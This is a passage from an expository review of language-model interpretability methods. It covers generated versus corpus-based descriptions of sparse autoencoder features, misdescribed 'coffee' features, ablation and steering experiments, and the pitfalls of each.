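Higher activations did not lead to better descriptions. A language model described each feature once from generated text and once from corpus passages, and a second model used each description to predict which unseen passages would activate the feature. The descriptions based on generated text identified 38% of the activating passages, compared with 71% for those based on the corpus. The descriptions based on generated text were better, however, at rejecting passages that did not activate the feature,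 so they were mainly too narrow.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues attribute this to the training, which rewards the single best-aligned text but not variety. By one measure of diversity, eight generated texts contained the equivalent of 2.2 distinct ones, compared with 2.9 for eight corpus passages. But choosing the most varied texts did not close the gap between the descriptions. The generator also failed on 29% of features related to lists and tables but only 0.1% of those related to topics. The researchers suspect that a direction alone does not determine the context some features need.

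To query a set of units, a researcher could build v with a 1 for each unit in the set and a 0 for every other unit. The resulting text would show what activates those units together at one token, but the score would not require them to stay active across a phrase.

### Coffee and coffins

A short list of words can expose a bad description. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested features of Llama 3.1 8B whose automatic descriptions contain the word "coffee" on a list of coffee-related terms. A feature described as "words related to coffee" was active for only two of the terms, "frappuccino" and "arabica". Another, described as "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff" and therefore also to "coffin". A third, described as being for drinks such as wine and coffee, was inactive for "coffee" alone but active in "cup of poison".

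Ronge and colleagues also took five coffee features from one layer and chose ten terms to match each feature's description. The intended feature had the strongest response for only two of the five lists.

These are selected examples, mostly from one subject, and a bare word is a hard test for a feature that needs context. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* gives a better idea of how common such failures are. For each feature, a language model read 15 passages that activated it and wrote ten similar ones, without first describing the feature. Of 1,347 features with highly rated descriptions, 82 (6%) were active in half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 (2%) in a fifth or fewer.

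Human judges, who did not know where each text came from, called 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of the real ones, so poor writing cannot explain most of the failures. However, the study left out rare features and those that often stayed off when the researchers shortened their example passages, and the problem could be more common among these.

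### When new inputs mislead

A newly written input can affect units in ways that never arise in ordinary text. Ronge and colleagues found that some features have very large activations at the marker that opens a text. A feature described as "occurrences of the word 'this'" reached 245 there. A one-word template puts the word directly after that marker, so the activations it produces may not be typical of the same word in the middle of a paragraph.

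Minimal pairs have a similar weakness if one of the sentences is ungrammatical. A unit whose activation rises in that sentence may be responding to the broken rule or to anything unexpected. The pairs with "record" avoid this problem because all four sentences are acceptable English.

Text from a language model usually reads naturally but can still differ from real text. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, about 28% of pairs of generated texts for the same feature shared a run of at least two tokens, compared with 18% of pairs of real examples. Checking for fluency is not enough. A separate language model assigned slightly higher probability to the text from De Schamphelaere and colleagues' generator than to the passages whose activations the generator was imitating, yet the generated texts led to narrow descriptions. The researchers also warn that a generator could produce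 degenerate text that scores well, and they have not tested how much more training would make the text deteriorate.

A researcher can guard against these problems by returning to the corpus. If a written phrase unexpectedly activates the units, the researcher can search the corpus for text that produces a similar activation pattern. Matches in ordinary text would show that the units don't respond only to artificial wording. If there are no matches even in a large and varied corpus, the phrase is weak evidence of how the network normally uses those units.

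### Switching units off

Testing whether the network uses the units requires an intervention, because units can respond to an input without affecting the next layer. In an ablation test, the researcher sets the units to zero, or to their average values, while the network runs, and measures how its predictions change. Suppose the query set for "a little prince" marks a noun phrase that has not yet reached its noun. Ablating those units at "little" should then lower the predicted probability that the next word is a noun. The effect should be larger than for random sets of the same size, and predictions outside noun phrases should change much less.

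A list of strong matches is a poor guide to what an intervention will do. Ronge and colleagues note that when Templeton and colleagues ablated a feature of Claude, an estimate of the feature's contribution to the output predicted the effect much better than the feature's activation did.

Ablating an SAE feature requires an extra precaution. The SAE only approximates the layer's activations h, so replacing them with its reconstruction changes the model's predictions before the researcher has altered any feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues give an edit that avoids this:

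h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

The vector z contains the original feature activations, z′ contains the edited ones, and the matrix D converts features back into the layer's activations. Only the effect of the edited features reaches the rest of the model.

Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, combined ablation with minimal pairs. The pairs cover 13 grammatical phenomena, and the two sentences in each pair differ by one word, which makes one of them ungrammatical. In six language models, Hardy and Padó chose the SAE features whose average activation rose most in the ungrammatical sentences, ablated them one layer at a time, and compared the results with those from ablating random features.

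If the chosen features detect violations, ablating them should make the ungrammatical sentences more probable, hardly change the probability of the grammatical ones, and have a greater effect on the ungrammatical ones. Across 78 cases (six models by 13 phenomena), and with the accompanying statistical tests, the first prediction held in at least one layer in 59 cases, the second in 12 and the third in 15. All three held together in only one case. Hardy and Padó conclude that the features often encode general fluency.

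The third condition is stricter than it sounds, because its formula requires the ablated model to give ungrammatical sentences a higher average log-probability than grammatical ones. For agreement between determiners and nouns in GPT-2, ablation had a fairly selective effect, raising the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.19 and that of grammatical ones by 0.05. The case still failed the condition because the ablated model gave the grammatical sentences a higher average. The failures on the second condition are therefore better evidence against dedicated violation detectors.

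Even so, the models may represent violations in a way this experiment could not detect. Hardy and Padó suggest that their score may have picked the wrong features, that the SAEs may have absorbed the right ones into others, or that the information may be spread over several layers.

When ablating a unit has no effect, the result is ambiguous, because the network may not use the unit or another unit may carry the same information. Suppose two units both mark noun phrases, and the next layer predicts a noun if either is on. Ablating one changes nothing, although the network uses both. This happened with the easier sentences in Lakretz and colleagues' experiment. Researchers can ablate several units together, but there are many combinations to try, and larger ablations do more general damage, which is easy to mistake for the expected effect.

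### Raising units

Steering raises or lowers the activations of chosen units or features to show how they affect what the network writes. When Ronge and colleagues raised a well-behaved coffee feature, Llama's continuation of "My favorite drink is" changed from a margarita to coffee. When they lowered the feature that responds to "coff" and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, it used words like "casket" instead of "coffin", which supports the explanation that the feature responds to spelling.

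Other results were less clear. Raising a tennis feature changed the favourite sport the model named from baseball to soccer at a low setting, and to tennis only at a higher one. Raising a feature for pigeons produced the American robin at every setting tried. Each of these results is a single continuation of a prompt, so it doesn't show how much more likely "tennis" or "pigeon" became. A better test would measure those words' probabilities over many prompts and compare them with the effect of raising random features by the same amount.

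Steering results can also differ from what a list of matches suggests without refuting it. Liu and colleagues studied 215 features with well-supported descriptions of both what activates the feature and what it promotes. The two descriptions were equivalent for only 29% of the features. For 64% they were different but related, as with a feature that responds to tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu. For the remaining 7%, they could not establish a connection. These shares are approximate, since two people who independently classified 40 features agreed on 70% of them. Units that are on in noun phrases might promote a noun, or the verb that follows the phrase, so the researcher should state the expected effect before steering.

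An intervention can even produce the expected effect by a route that the network does not normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an example from Makelov and colleagues, which a layer with two units can illustrate. The first unit is 1 in noun phrases and 0 elsewhere, but it has no effect on the next layer. The second is always 0, but raising it would make the network predict a noun. Suppose a researcher takes another phrase, where both units are 0, and copies in the part of a noun phrase's activation that lies along the diagonal between the two units. The activation becomes (0.5, 0.5), and the network predicts a noun because of the second unit, which plays no part in its ordinary behaviour. Ablating each unit separately would reveal the mistake, since neither ablation would change the network's predictions.

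Copying the activations of individual units between the sentences of a minimal pair reduces this risk. The researcher runs the network on "They want the" and "They want to", copies the query set's activations at "the" into the second sentence at "to", and checks whether a noun becomes more likely as the next word. Every unit then has a value it takes in ordinary text, although the network may never normally produce the combination of copied and unchanged values.
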